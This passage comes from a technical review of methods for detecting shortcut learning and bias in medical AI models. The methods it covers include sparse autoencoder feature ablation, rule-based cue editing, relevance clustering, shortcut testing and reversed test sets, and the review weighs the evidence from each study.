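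The comparison with White patients doesn't rule this out. Ahsan and Wallace found no middle-layer feature specific to White people, since the candidates also responded to phrases like "white blood cell", so they used features from later layers. They also chose α using the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is. This favors values of α that produce a large effect, although they chose it on 100 separate accounts.

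### Removing race from invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace next had the models write 500 descriptions of invented patients for each medical condition, including the patient's race. The table shows the share of Black patients with no change, with the race feature ablated, and with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition and model | No change | Ablation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
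| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Ablation reduced the share more than the instruction did for all three conditions. Some of the reduction may come from replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which loses some information. The researchers don't report a run with the reconstruction alone. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the models have to write the patient's race and the feature responds to a word for it.

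### Removing race from decisions about patients

In more realistic tasks, the models used a hospital account to judge whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or decided whether a patient in an invented case should get pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and kept the medical facts the same. This directly tests whether the models rely on race.

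They measured the output as m, the model's score (logit) for "Yes" minus its score for "No". To estimate how much a feature contributes to m for an input x, they used

E = Σ [m(x) − m(x | do(zₜ = 0))], summed over the tokens t

Here zₜ is the feature's strength at token t, which the researchers set to zero. A positive E means the feature pushes the answer toward "Yes". For the pain cases, they reversed the sign of m to find features that push toward refusing medication.

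None of the seven race-related features collected in the 2B model or the nine in the 9B model had an average effect above about 0.07. The next table compares the effect of changing the patient's race in the text with the effect of ablating all these features together.

| Task | Model | Change in m from a White to a Black patient | Reduction in m after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
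| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five differences between Black and White patients were statistically significant. The largest, 0.51, multiplies the odds of "Yes" versus "No" by about 1.7. In the pain cases, the 2B model favored Black patients and the 9B model favored White patients.

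The percentages in the last column can be misleading because they compare the ablation's effect with the whole output instead of with the racial gap. The gap shrank by about a tenth (0.05) for fibroids and about a sixth (0.03) for gestational hypertension, and didn't change in the other three tasks. Ablating race features in five layers at once did not help noticeably; the largest reduction in m was 3.0%.

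Adding the plain instruction "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" did better, reducing the gap significantly in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, however, it overcorrected and pushed the answers for White patients toward "Yes".

This is the clearest case so far in which feature ablation missed a known dependence. The edited cases show that race affected the output, but an auditor with only the ablation results would have concluded that race hardly mattered, even after searching specifically for race features.

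Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread across many in realistic ones, where it is entangled with clinical concepts. Removing the race information would then also remove medical information. An auditor would have to decide whether each clinical feature is what the paper calls "race information in disguise".

The experiments don't test this explanation against others. The dictionaries may lack some features that matter in clinical notes, or may leave some information about race in the part of the activations they don't capture. The model may also have used race in earlier layers to change how it represents the rest of the case, so ablation in the middle layer would come too late.

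### Multiple-choice and free-text triage

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested whether a model's triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) depends on whether it must pick a letter or can answer in its own words. The answer format is medically irrelevant, but it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense because it doesn't predict the label.

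The study used 60 cases and four levels of care: stay at home (A), see a doctor within a few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department (D). The patient description was identical in both formats, and the multiple-choice version only added 50 to 60 tokens of options and instructions. For each case, the researchers also assigned the options to the letters in all 23 other possible orders.

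| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, reordered | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% |

Changing the answer format raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The differences between the original multiple-choice version and free text were statistically significant for the two Gemma models but not for Qwen.

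To find out where in the models the difference arises, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used existing dictionaries with 16,384 features for the Gemma models and 65,536 for Qwen. In each layer they studied, they selected three features that were active on medical prompts but rarely on others. These features responded the same way to the patient's description in both formats. The researchers acknowledge that this is largely unavoidable, because the models process text from left to right and the description comes before the answer options.

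The more interesting result concerns the last token before a multiple-choice answer, where the medical features were inactive in all 60 cases and all three models. The researchers calculated how much each feature f contributes directly to the score of a letter:

contribution = a_f (d_f · u)

Here a_f is the feature's strength at that token, d_f is its decoder direction, and u is the direction that raises the letter's score. Features that were most active on the options and instructions accounted for 93.2% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma 3 4B and 91.9% in Gemma 3 12B. The three medical features contributed nothing because they were inactive (a_f = 0).

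### Why a share of 90% doesn't show what decides the answer

Information about the patient must have affected the answers, even though these numbers seem to show that only the format did. Gemma 3 12B was right 81.7% of the time, while random guessing would be right 37.5% of the time, given that half of the cases have two acceptable answers. The patient information may have reached the answer through features that the researchers had classified as format features, because they sorted features only by where in the prompt each was most active.

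Two other analyses in the study support the same conclusion. At that last token, a probe still separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B, although it was close to chance in Qwen (0.53). For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers also used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation vector in words. All 60 of its descriptions were mainly about the answer format but also mentioned medical content.

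Adding up absolute contributions also overstates the influence of some features. A feature that raises the scores of A, B, C and D by the same amount adds a lot to the total without affecting which letter the model chooses. The formula leaves out any effect a feature has through later layers.

The interventions had much less effect than one would expect from the 90% share. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ablated or steered features associated with the difference between formats in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. They therefore treat these features as correlates of the format effect, not its cause.

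Reordering the options explained more about Gemma 3 4B and required no dictionary. In all 14 cases that the model got right only in free text, it had chosen B in the multiple-choice version when the right answer was C. Across the reordered versions, its choices followed the content of the options rather than their letters, so it did not simply prefer B. Its accuracy also rose almost to the free-text level. The original order had apparently lowered accuracy by interacting with the model's preference for certain recommendations.

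### Catalogs of imaging features

With the general prompt, Fel and colleagues found electrocardiogram leads, burned-in text and image borders for chest X-rays, but they tested only whether the model relied on drains. Feature catalogs for other types of images contain even less about devices and sites, partly because of how researchers choose and label the features.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained dictionaries on two image models using 909,873 CT and MRI slices from ten institutions. A language model described 250 features for each image model. The descriptions covered scan type, imaging plane, anatomy and patient demographics, but the paper reports no features for a scanner or institution.

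Wesp and colleagues selected the 250 features with the highest consistency scores, which they calculated from the organs visible in the images. A feature that responds to one hospital's scanner was unlikely to be selected, because it would be active on many different organs and get a low score. The language model received the images along with the scan type, orientation, anatomy and demographics, but not the institution.

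Ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance of one model's full activations on anatomical classification. This shows only that those features contain the relevant information, because the catalog does not test whether the model relies on them.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) came closer to testing what a model relies on. Nakka studied a model that detects masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer) in mammograms, using a dataset of about 20,000 images. He ranked the features by their average strength in images with and without the finding, then either kept only the top features or removed them. In several cases, keeping as few as ten features almost restored the original AUROC, and removing more than ten lowered it sharply, so the predictions depend on a small group of features.

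Nakka calls some of these features confounding because they respond to the background instead of the annotated abnormality. His main example is a feature that is highly active in images both with and without suspicious calcifications. But a feature that adds the same amount to every image's score can't help tell the images apart. His example ranks high because the ranking uses average strength, not the difference between the two groups. Nakka removed features only in groups, so the results don't show how much any single background feature matters. He also doesn't identify what in the background these features respond to, such as a marker or a device.

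### Features specific to a group of patients

*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) compared models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. The researchers trained the same type of network separately on scans of adults with glioma (a kind of brain tumor), children with glioma, glioma patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and healthy people. They then trained a dictionary for each network and matched features with similar encoder and decoder directions across networks. The adult network shared 58.9% of its features with the children's network and 43.2% with the African one.

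The researchers suggest that the lower figure for the African scans reflects differences in scanners and image quality, but they don't identify a feature for either. Some of the mismatch may be unrelated to the patients, because retraining alone changes a dictionary. In the UK Biobank study by Antal and colleagues, only 53% of the features with enough data recurred in at least two of three dictionaries. The proper baseline would be the overlap between two networks trained on the same group of patients.

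Steering shows that some of the features specific to one network affect its performance. Changing those specific to the adult network strongly affected its performance on adults and had less effect on its performance on children and on African patients. Changing random features had little effect.

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues applied the adult network to children. It marked far too much edema (swelling around the tumor). Its Dice score for edema, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas, was only 39.4%. Suppressing edema-related features raised the score to 74.2%, while a standard cleanup step that filters the predicted areas without using a dictionary raised it to 60.0%.

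This is evidence that the model relies on features that don't transfer well from adults to children. But these features represent a real medical finding, not a device or a site, so a reviewer looking only for artifacts would have had no reason to remove them.

### Catalogs of health-record features

Sainsbury and colleagues studied a model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and other events. Their example features are all medical. One responds to signs of heart damage together with a high white blood cell count, and another to the sedatives that patients on ventilators often receive.

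They tested reliance with a well-known drug effect. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the result of a clotting test called the INR. They suppressed features for high INR values and measured how much the warfarin effect changed in the model's simulated patient histories. The largest change, −0.140, was not significant because individual random groups of features produced changes of up to −0.14, although their average was −0.055. The other three experiments also found no significant change, and one result went in the wrong direction. Without the random groups for comparison, an auditor could easily have taken −0.140 as proof that the model relied on these features.

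The same study contains another case of label leakage. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.997 with features from complete hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, which include events such as orders for comfort care. It fell to 0.836 with features from only the first 48 hours.

The 48-hour figure also shows that the dictionary lost information that predicts death. The model's original activations scored 0.914, and counting the events in the record scored 0.864. A shortcut could therefore also be missing from the dictionary's features.

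Of these catalogs, the one by Antal and colleagues contains the most about how staff recorded the data, including features for placeholder dates and primary care diagnoses. The researchers did not steer these features, but they did steer three others, for asthma, acid reflux and appendicitis. Strengthening each one raised the model's score for the matching disease, even at points in the record where a different diagnosis was correct.

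One of these features responds mainly to asthma diagnoses and is stronger than expected in April and May. The researchers took asthma diagnoses on which it was inactive and changed their dates to April, and it became active in 80.5% of cases. Asthma may be worse in spring, but the feature responds to the recorded date, which can differ from when the illness began. This can make it hard to separate the effects of illness from those of record-keeping.

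*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* describes another model trained on MIMIC-IV, in which single features seem to match known syndromes. The researchers also tested how features in one layer affect features in later layers. This goes further than listing features, but it doesn't establish that they affect the model's predictions about patients.

| Study | Features for devices, sites or record-keeping | Test of reliance |
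|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | Type of scan and imaging plane | None |
| Nakka | Unidentified background areas | Keeping or removing groups of features |
| Ahmed and colleagues | None identified, though scanners may explain some differences | Steering of group-specific and edema features |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | None reported | Suppression of INR features, not significant |
| Antal and colleagues | Placeholder dates, primary care and years of diagnosis | Steering of three disease features only |

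### Billing and coding

Neither Sainsbury and colleagues nor Antal and colleagues report a feature related to billing, but this is weak evidence that their models lack one. Sainsbury and colleagues describe only five features in detail, from dictionaries of 3,072 entries each. Antal and colleagues cataloged thousands, but the information they compared them with covers the source of each diagnosis, such as primary care or self-report, not how the care was paid for.

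The usual way of checking features can also miss that a feature reflects billing practices. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* validates its features against groups of diagnosis codes. If a hospital started coding kidney failure more often for financial reasons, a feature that tracked this change would match the codes closely and pass the check.

*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) applies dictionary learning to automated medical coding, in which a model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes for billing. The study tested how much the model relied on the learned features by ablating them. The first dictionaries contained many irrelevant features because the researchers had trained them partly on padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Even so, ablation strongly affected the model's performance, and about 500 features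 accounted for many of the effects.

These results show that the features help to determine the codes, but not whether the codes are medically right. A coding model learns from the codes that hospitals assigned, so it is supposed to reproduce their habits, including any that developed for financial reasons. Ablating a feature for such a habit would make the model score worse against those codes. Determining whether a feature reflects such a habit or the disease again requires evidence other than codes, such as laboratory results.

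## Ways to detect shortcuts without a feature dictionary

Researchers have also looked for shortcuts without training a sparse autoencoder. They have written suspected cues as rules, grouped images by what mattered for the prediction, made models encode an attribute more or less strongly, and compared the weights of two classifiers. Most of these methods can only test a cue that someone has already named, but two can suggest new ones, as dictionary features do.

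### Writing cues as rules and editing them out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method for text classifiers in which a language model proposes cues and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The code makes it possible to count automatically how often a cue accompanies each label, and later to check that an edit has removed it.

Their main test used models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The method has four steps:

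1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It proposed 625, and removing faulty and duplicate rules left 172.
2. A statistical test checks which rules go with which label, first on one part of the data and then on another. The researchers kept the ten rules with the best scores.
3. The researchers look at examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the trained model relies on the cue, it should choose that label too often.
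4. A language model rewrites examples so that the rule returns false but the relation between the sentences stays the same. A second language model checks the meaning.

The fourth step measures reliance as the change in the model's probability for the label y that goes with the cue:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. They tested two older language models trained on the same sentence pairs: BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. The table shows five of these cues, with changes in probability that appear to be BERT's.

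| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Change in probability (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implied | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
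| An absolute word in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio describes only the data. For the last cue, 83% of matching pairs were contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. Each label made up a third of the sample, so the odds of contradiction for other pairs were about 1 to 2, and the odds ratio is about 10.

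### Why a correlation in the data is not reliance

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is the study's best evidence that the data alone cannot show which cues a model uses. Both models learned from the same data, so every cue had the same odds ratio for both. Yet removing three of the cues that BERT used changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points, a change indistinguishable from zero.

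Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the last cue in the table, which has the highest odds ratio but doesn't count as used by either model. This is weaker evidence, because the listed drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drops for two of the cues that BERT did use. The rule matches only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples for a significant result.

In another test, the researchers trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The 13 cues they could test across two datasets were lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Each edit had to remove these words while preserving the review's opinion, so "terrible" had to be replaced with another negative expression. The edits changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points in one dataset and 0.7 in the other, and the researchers found that BERT used none of the cues. This shows that BERT doesn't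 depend on those particular words, but it could still depend on emotional language in general, which is the real evidence in this task.

The method doesn't distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones. On a dataset of online comments, it confirmed all ten cues for detecting toxic comments. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a developer who removed every confirmed cue would make the classifier worse. Six other cues contained names of religious, ethnic or other groups, and removing these lowered the probability by 43 to 52 points. These cues are more clearly a problem, since a comment isn't toxic just because it mentions Muslims.

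These figures are upper limits, because the language model removed all the confirmed cues in a comment at once. When it removed only one at a time, exclamations no longer had a significant effect on BERT. In a check of 100 accepted edits to the sentence pairs, 94 kept the correct label.

### How well rules find unsuspected cues

The comments dataset also allows a rough test of discovery, because its creators had labeled eight identity groups. The language model did not have access to those labels, but its rules covered every group except "male" and "female". A simpler method, which ranks single words by how strongly they are associated with the toxicity label, returned only insults in its top ten. However, the link between identity terms and toxicity labels is well known, and the language model may have already learned it in training.

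Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to balance the data for retraining BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% when the groups came from single words that had passed the same statistical tests. With a different repair method, the single words did better than the rules (69.3% against 66.0%). The rules' advantage in finding cues is therefore modest and depends on the repair method.

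This method only works for cues that someone can write as a rule, which excludes topic, writing style and anything else spread over a text. The restriction matters less for hospital notes, where template headers, tick-boxes and line breaks are easy to write as rules and to remove. Removing them from the notes after training would test whether the hospital mortality model relies on them. The audit of that model lacked such a test, and deleting the artifacts before training does not provide one. Billing habits are harder to test. The phrase "acute kidney failure" is also easy to write as a rule, but removing it changes what the note says about the patient.

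### Auditing the data before training

The first two steps of UNMASK need no trained model, so a developer can use them to audit a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people had marked as better or worse. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals always had the same label, with an odds ratio of 161. In another of the dataset's six parts, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length and formatting.

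These findings are ambiguous in the same way as the insults. Refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so a model trained on these data might learn something sensible from the refusals, or it might learn only to apologize. In one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. The researchers note that this part may contain no surface cues, or only cues that their rules can't express.

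The contrast and sharpness detectors for COVID-19 X-rays were also data audits, and they measured properties that no simple rule about an image could capture. But someone had to think of contrast and sharpness first. Either kind of audit takes little computation compared with training a model, and a bad result can be reason enough to collect better data. A clean result covers only the cues that the audit could express. Even with a long list of cues, it is hard to tell which ones a particular model will use.

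### Grouping images by what mattered for the prediction

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find shortcuts in a trained model without a list of suspected ones. The method extends Reveal2Revise, an earlier framework that finds a shortcut, represents it as a direction in the model's activations, trains the model to ignore it, and tests the model again.

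To find candidate shortcuts, the researchers start with the model's output score and divide it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to how much each contributed. This gives every image a list of relevance scores, and Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters images with similar lists. A small group far from the rest may contain images that the model classifies in an unusual way, for example by relying on a ruler in the picture. A person has to look at the group and decide whether the model is using a shortcut. The researchers also clustered the neurons.

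Once a person has identified some images with the ruler, a linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of other images. Its weights form a direction h, called a concept activation vector. Every other image x, with activations a(x), gets a score:

s = h · a(x)

The person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels, and retrains the classifier. This direction serves much the same purpose as one in a feature dictionary, but it exists only for a cue that someone has already noticed.

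Pahde and colleagues planted an artifact in one class in each of four medical datasets. To test whether models relied on the artifact, they added it to every test case.

| Planted artifact | Training cases with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% of melanomas | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Timestamp on images of the digestive tract | 10% of diseased cases | 0.97 | 0.60 |
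| Extra brightness on chest X-rays | 10% of enlarged hearts | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Noise in one lead of a heart recording | 50% of cases with thickened heart muscle | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The model for heart recordings also relied on its artifact. Its false positive rate for thickened heart muscle rose from 0% to 43%, although its accuracy, a coarse measure across 23 conditions, hardly changed.

Ranking cues by their association with the label could miss cues like the timestamp. Its AUROC is only 0.55 by the single-cue formula, yet adding it to every image reduced accuracy by 37 points. The timestamp was rare in training, but it always predicted the correct label when it appeared.

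### What clustering can miss

Pahde and colleagues found all the artifacts they studied, but no single form of clustering worked for all of them. Grouping the images revealed the extra brightness, but grouping the neurons did not, because it is hard to recognize brightness as what a set of example images has in common. A dictionary feature for brightness would be hard to label for the same reason. The noise in the heart recordings was so common in its class that the affected cases looked typical rather than unusual. A different method, which describes the model's typical ways of reaching a prediction, showed that relying on the noise was one of them.

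The researchers also found cues they had not planted, including rulers, adhesive bandages, light reflections and pacemakers. Some of these were already known to be in the datasets, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the search would work for someone new to the data. One group of neurons in the melanoma model responded to a bluish tint. The tint could come from the camera or from the lesion itself, and clustering alone can't show which.

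The choice of layer mattered too. In one network, a direction for pacemakers detected them in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70 at an early layer and 0.98 at a later one. An auditor who trains a dictionary at only one layer could likewise choose a layer where the shortcut is harder to detect.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation between cue and label. They wanted it to sort images into groups by label and cue, since all but one of the repair methods they compared need such groups. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. Medical developers often face this situation. The researchers know of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labeling the images by hand.

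The exception among the repair methods also worked the most consistently. It generates slightly altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data. Comparing an altered image with the original also helps show what the model responds to, as the generated X-rays did in the COVID-19 research.

### Making a model encode an attribute more or less strongly

An editor can remove a header from a note, but nobody can cut a patient's age out of an X-ray. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore change how much the model knows about age. They give it a second task, predicting the patient's age, and train the layers that both tasks share to reduce

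disease error + s × age error

The shared layers learn to encode age more strongly when s is positive and to make age harder to predict when s is negative. Brown and colleagues trained five models at each of 25 values of s, for a total of 125. For each model, they measured how well a new classifier could predict age from the activations, how accurate the diagnoses were, and how much the error rates varied with age.

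Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute, such as age, that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, that indicates a shortcut. The table shows the results for effusion (fluid around the lungs). Encoding was measured by the error in predicting age, where a larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that models encoding age less were fairer.

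| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by age | Removed | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Deliberately biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The method responded as it should when Brown and colleagues strengthened or removed the correlation. The same experiment shows that encoding alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. The researchers compared models from which they could read age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

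The same test gave a positive result for race. In models that detect an enlarged heart on X-rays, stronger encoding of race correlated (0.47) with a larger gap in error rates between Black and White patients. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so the original model's use of race brought no benefit.

For acne, the researchers concluded that there was no shortcut. Their skin model encoded age strongly, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than others, and performance varied by up to 53% per decade. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.18 and not significant. This is close to the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the opposite conclusions depend on a small difference. In both cases, how strongly the model encodes age explains only a small part of the unfairness.

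The test requires the attribute for every patient and enough computing power to train the model many times. It could use hospital or template instead of age if someone had recorded them. Because the test evaluates a training method on a dataset, a hospital couldn't use it to check a finished product it had bought.

### Detectors that read an attribute from the activations

ShortKit-ML, a toolkit by Cajas and colleagues, works on stored activations and doesn't require retraining. Three of its detectors always raise false alarms, so the researchers recommend relying on agreement among many. When they required at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree, the false alarms disappeared. This rule also detected shortcuts that shifted the affected activations by half a standard deviation or more, but it missed those that shifted them by 0.2 standard deviations, where only five detectors agreed.

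On real chest X-rays, probes detected patient sex but not race, while several other detectors flagged both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that an audit based on linear probes could miss information about race that a model contains. This may be true, but their evidence is weak. On one of the two X-ray datasets, 5 of 13 detectors flagged race. The five that flagged most often include the three that always raise false alarms and a fourth that did so on artificial activations with 512 numbers, fewer than the 768 in at least one of the X-ray models. That may leave only one informative detector. The detectors also gave identical results for age and race on every model, as they would if most of them were responding to something other than the attribute.

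Since even a reliable detector would show only encoding, Cajas and colleagues treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

### Comparing the weights of two classifiers

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to get from encoding to reliance with little extra work. The researchers freeze a trained model and train a new last layer to predict an attribute such as the scanner. They then compare the new layer's weights with those of the original task:

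cos = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the classifiers for a diagnosis and a scanner, reduced to the main directions in which the activations vary. A value near zero means the two classifiers use different combinations of activations.

In the main experiment, a network identified which part of a fetus an ultrasound image showed. A new last layer could identify the scanner from the network's activations with an AUROC of 0.914, but its weights were nearly unrelated to those of the original last layer. The researchers then built a training set in which most images of each body part came from one scanner, including 700 of 1,000 images of the thigh bone. The network's test accuracy stayed about the same, but its last-layer weights became more closely aligned with the weights used to identify the scanner.

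The researchers also examined a published model that predicts premature birth. Its weights aligned moderately with those of a classifier for cervical length, which doctors use to assess this risk, and only weakly with those of a classifier for the scanner. They aligned strongly with those of a classifier for birth weight, but that classifier was so inaccurate (an AUROC of 0.61) that the researchers considered the result meaningless.

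A high cosine is ambiguous, since the diagnosis classifier may use signs of the scanner or the scanner classifier may use signs of the diagnosis. A low cosine is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests when it concludes that shortcut learning can be ruled out. Suppose that switching to another scanner adds 1 to each of two activations, and that differences in anatomy make the first activation vary much more than the second. The best scanner classifier would rely almost entirely on the second activation, with weights close to (0, 1). A diagnosis classifier with weights (1, 0) would have a cosine of about zero with it, but switching scanners would still raise the diagnosis score by 1.

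Probe directions had the same weakness in the experiment with landbirds and waterbirds. Pahde and colleagues recommend using one vector to detect a cue and another to model how the cue changes the activations. An auditor could instead compare the diagnosis weights with the average difference in activations between scanners, among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Reversing the correlation in the test data

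If the attribute is recorded, an auditor can also test whether a model relies on it by selecting test cases in which it would suggest the wrong answer. Müller and Berens (2026) did this when comparing repair methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained models to detect effusion on X-rays, 95% of which showed either a woman without effusion or a man with it. They then tested the models on the original test set, a balanced one, and one in which the link between sex and effusion was reversed.

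| Training method | AUROC, original | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the activations used for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Repeating images from rare groups | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| The same, plus a penalty that separates sex from effusion | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The ordinary model's scores on the first two test sets are mediocre, but they don't show that sex is the reason. Only the reversed set reveals the shortcut, because the model scores below chance on it. Like external validation, such a test works only if the link between cue and label differs from that in the training data. Here the auditor ensures that it differs, but needs to know the attribute for every test case and have enough cases that break the pattern.

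The last column again shows that encoding sex is different from relying on it. The two repaired models did almost equally well on the reversed test, although sex was much easier to read from the first than from the second (guessing would give 50%). A probe would therefore have made the first look considerably worse. The remaining trace of sex made little difference to detecting effusion, but Müller and Berens regard it as a flaw in the representation, and it could matter if someone reused the activations for another task.

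They also varied the strength of the correlation. In a simpler task with handwritten digits, where line thickness was the cue, the repair methods did not help substantially until the cue agreed with the label in more than 85% of cases. At 98%, the best methods raised AUROC by 25 to 30 points. The model in that task apparently relied on the cue only when the cue was almost always right, which is also the case in most experiments with a planted shortcut.

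### Comparison with dictionary inspection

None of these results shows whether a dictionary would have found more. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their rules with word statistics and a language model's untested suggestions, while Pahde and colleagues left sparse autoencoders to future work. For fixed text in hospital notes, rules and edits seem better to start with because they take fewer resources and test the model's reliance on the actual input. A dictionary is more useful for cues that no rule can express and nobody has recorded. Clustering is the closest alternative for such cues, and both methods depend on a person or a language model recognizing what a group of examples has in common.

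| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Can suggest unsuspected cues | Tests reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and edits (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Training texts and the model's outputs | Task labels | Yes, if a rule can express them | Yes, by editing the input |
| Rules applied to data alone (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Dataset only | Task labels | Yes, with the same limit | No |
| Clustering by relevance (Pahde and colleagues) | Images and the model's internals | Task labels, and a person to judge the groups | Yes | Partly; fully if the artifact can be added to images |
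| Stronger or weaker encoding (Brown and colleagues) | Training data and many training runs | Task labels and the attribute | No | Yes, for the training method |
| Detectors on activations (Cajas and colleagues) | Stored activations | Task labels and the attribute | No | No |
| Weight comparison (*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*) | Activations and the last layer | The attribute | No | Partly; a low value can mislead |
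| Reversed test set (Müller and Berens) | The model's outputs | Task labels and the attribute | No | Yes, if the groups are otherwise similar |
| Dictionary inspection | The model's internals | None to train the dictionary, but a judge for the features | Yes, if the dictionary has a feature for them | Only with ablation or steering |

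## How reliable dictionary features are as detectors

Inspecting a dictionary can reveal an unsuspected cue only if the dictionary has a feature for it and someone recognizes what that feature means. Researchers have tested how often each condition fails, mostly on general-purpose language models rather than medical ones.

### Information missing from the dictionary

A dictionary can lack features for things the model clearly knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough even though a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

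The missing information can matter most on unfamiliar data. In a progress report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained two probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, one on the model's activations and the other on a dictionary's reconstruction of them. The second probe scored 0.002 lower than the first on requests similar to the training data and 0.048 lower on new kinds of requests.

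Training the dictionary on narrower text helps. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for two small Gemma models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from exams. These dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations than the general-purpose dictionaries that Google published for the same models. A linear formula also predicted less of the remaining error from the activations, which suggests that the dictionaries missed fewer simple features.

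These medical dictionaries would not necessarily be better at finding shortcuts. The researchers put every question into the same format so that the dictionaries would not learn features for the structure of the text. A template shortcut in hospital notes would be in that structure, so an auditor should train the dictionary on notes in their original form.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often split one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate features for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l. An auditor who ablates only one of the features for a split cue leaves the rest in place.

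Absorption is harder to notice because a feature stays inactive on some inputs that fit its label. One feature in a Gemma model seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not respond to "short". Instead, a separate feature for the word "short" was active and also encoded its first letter. Ablating that feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

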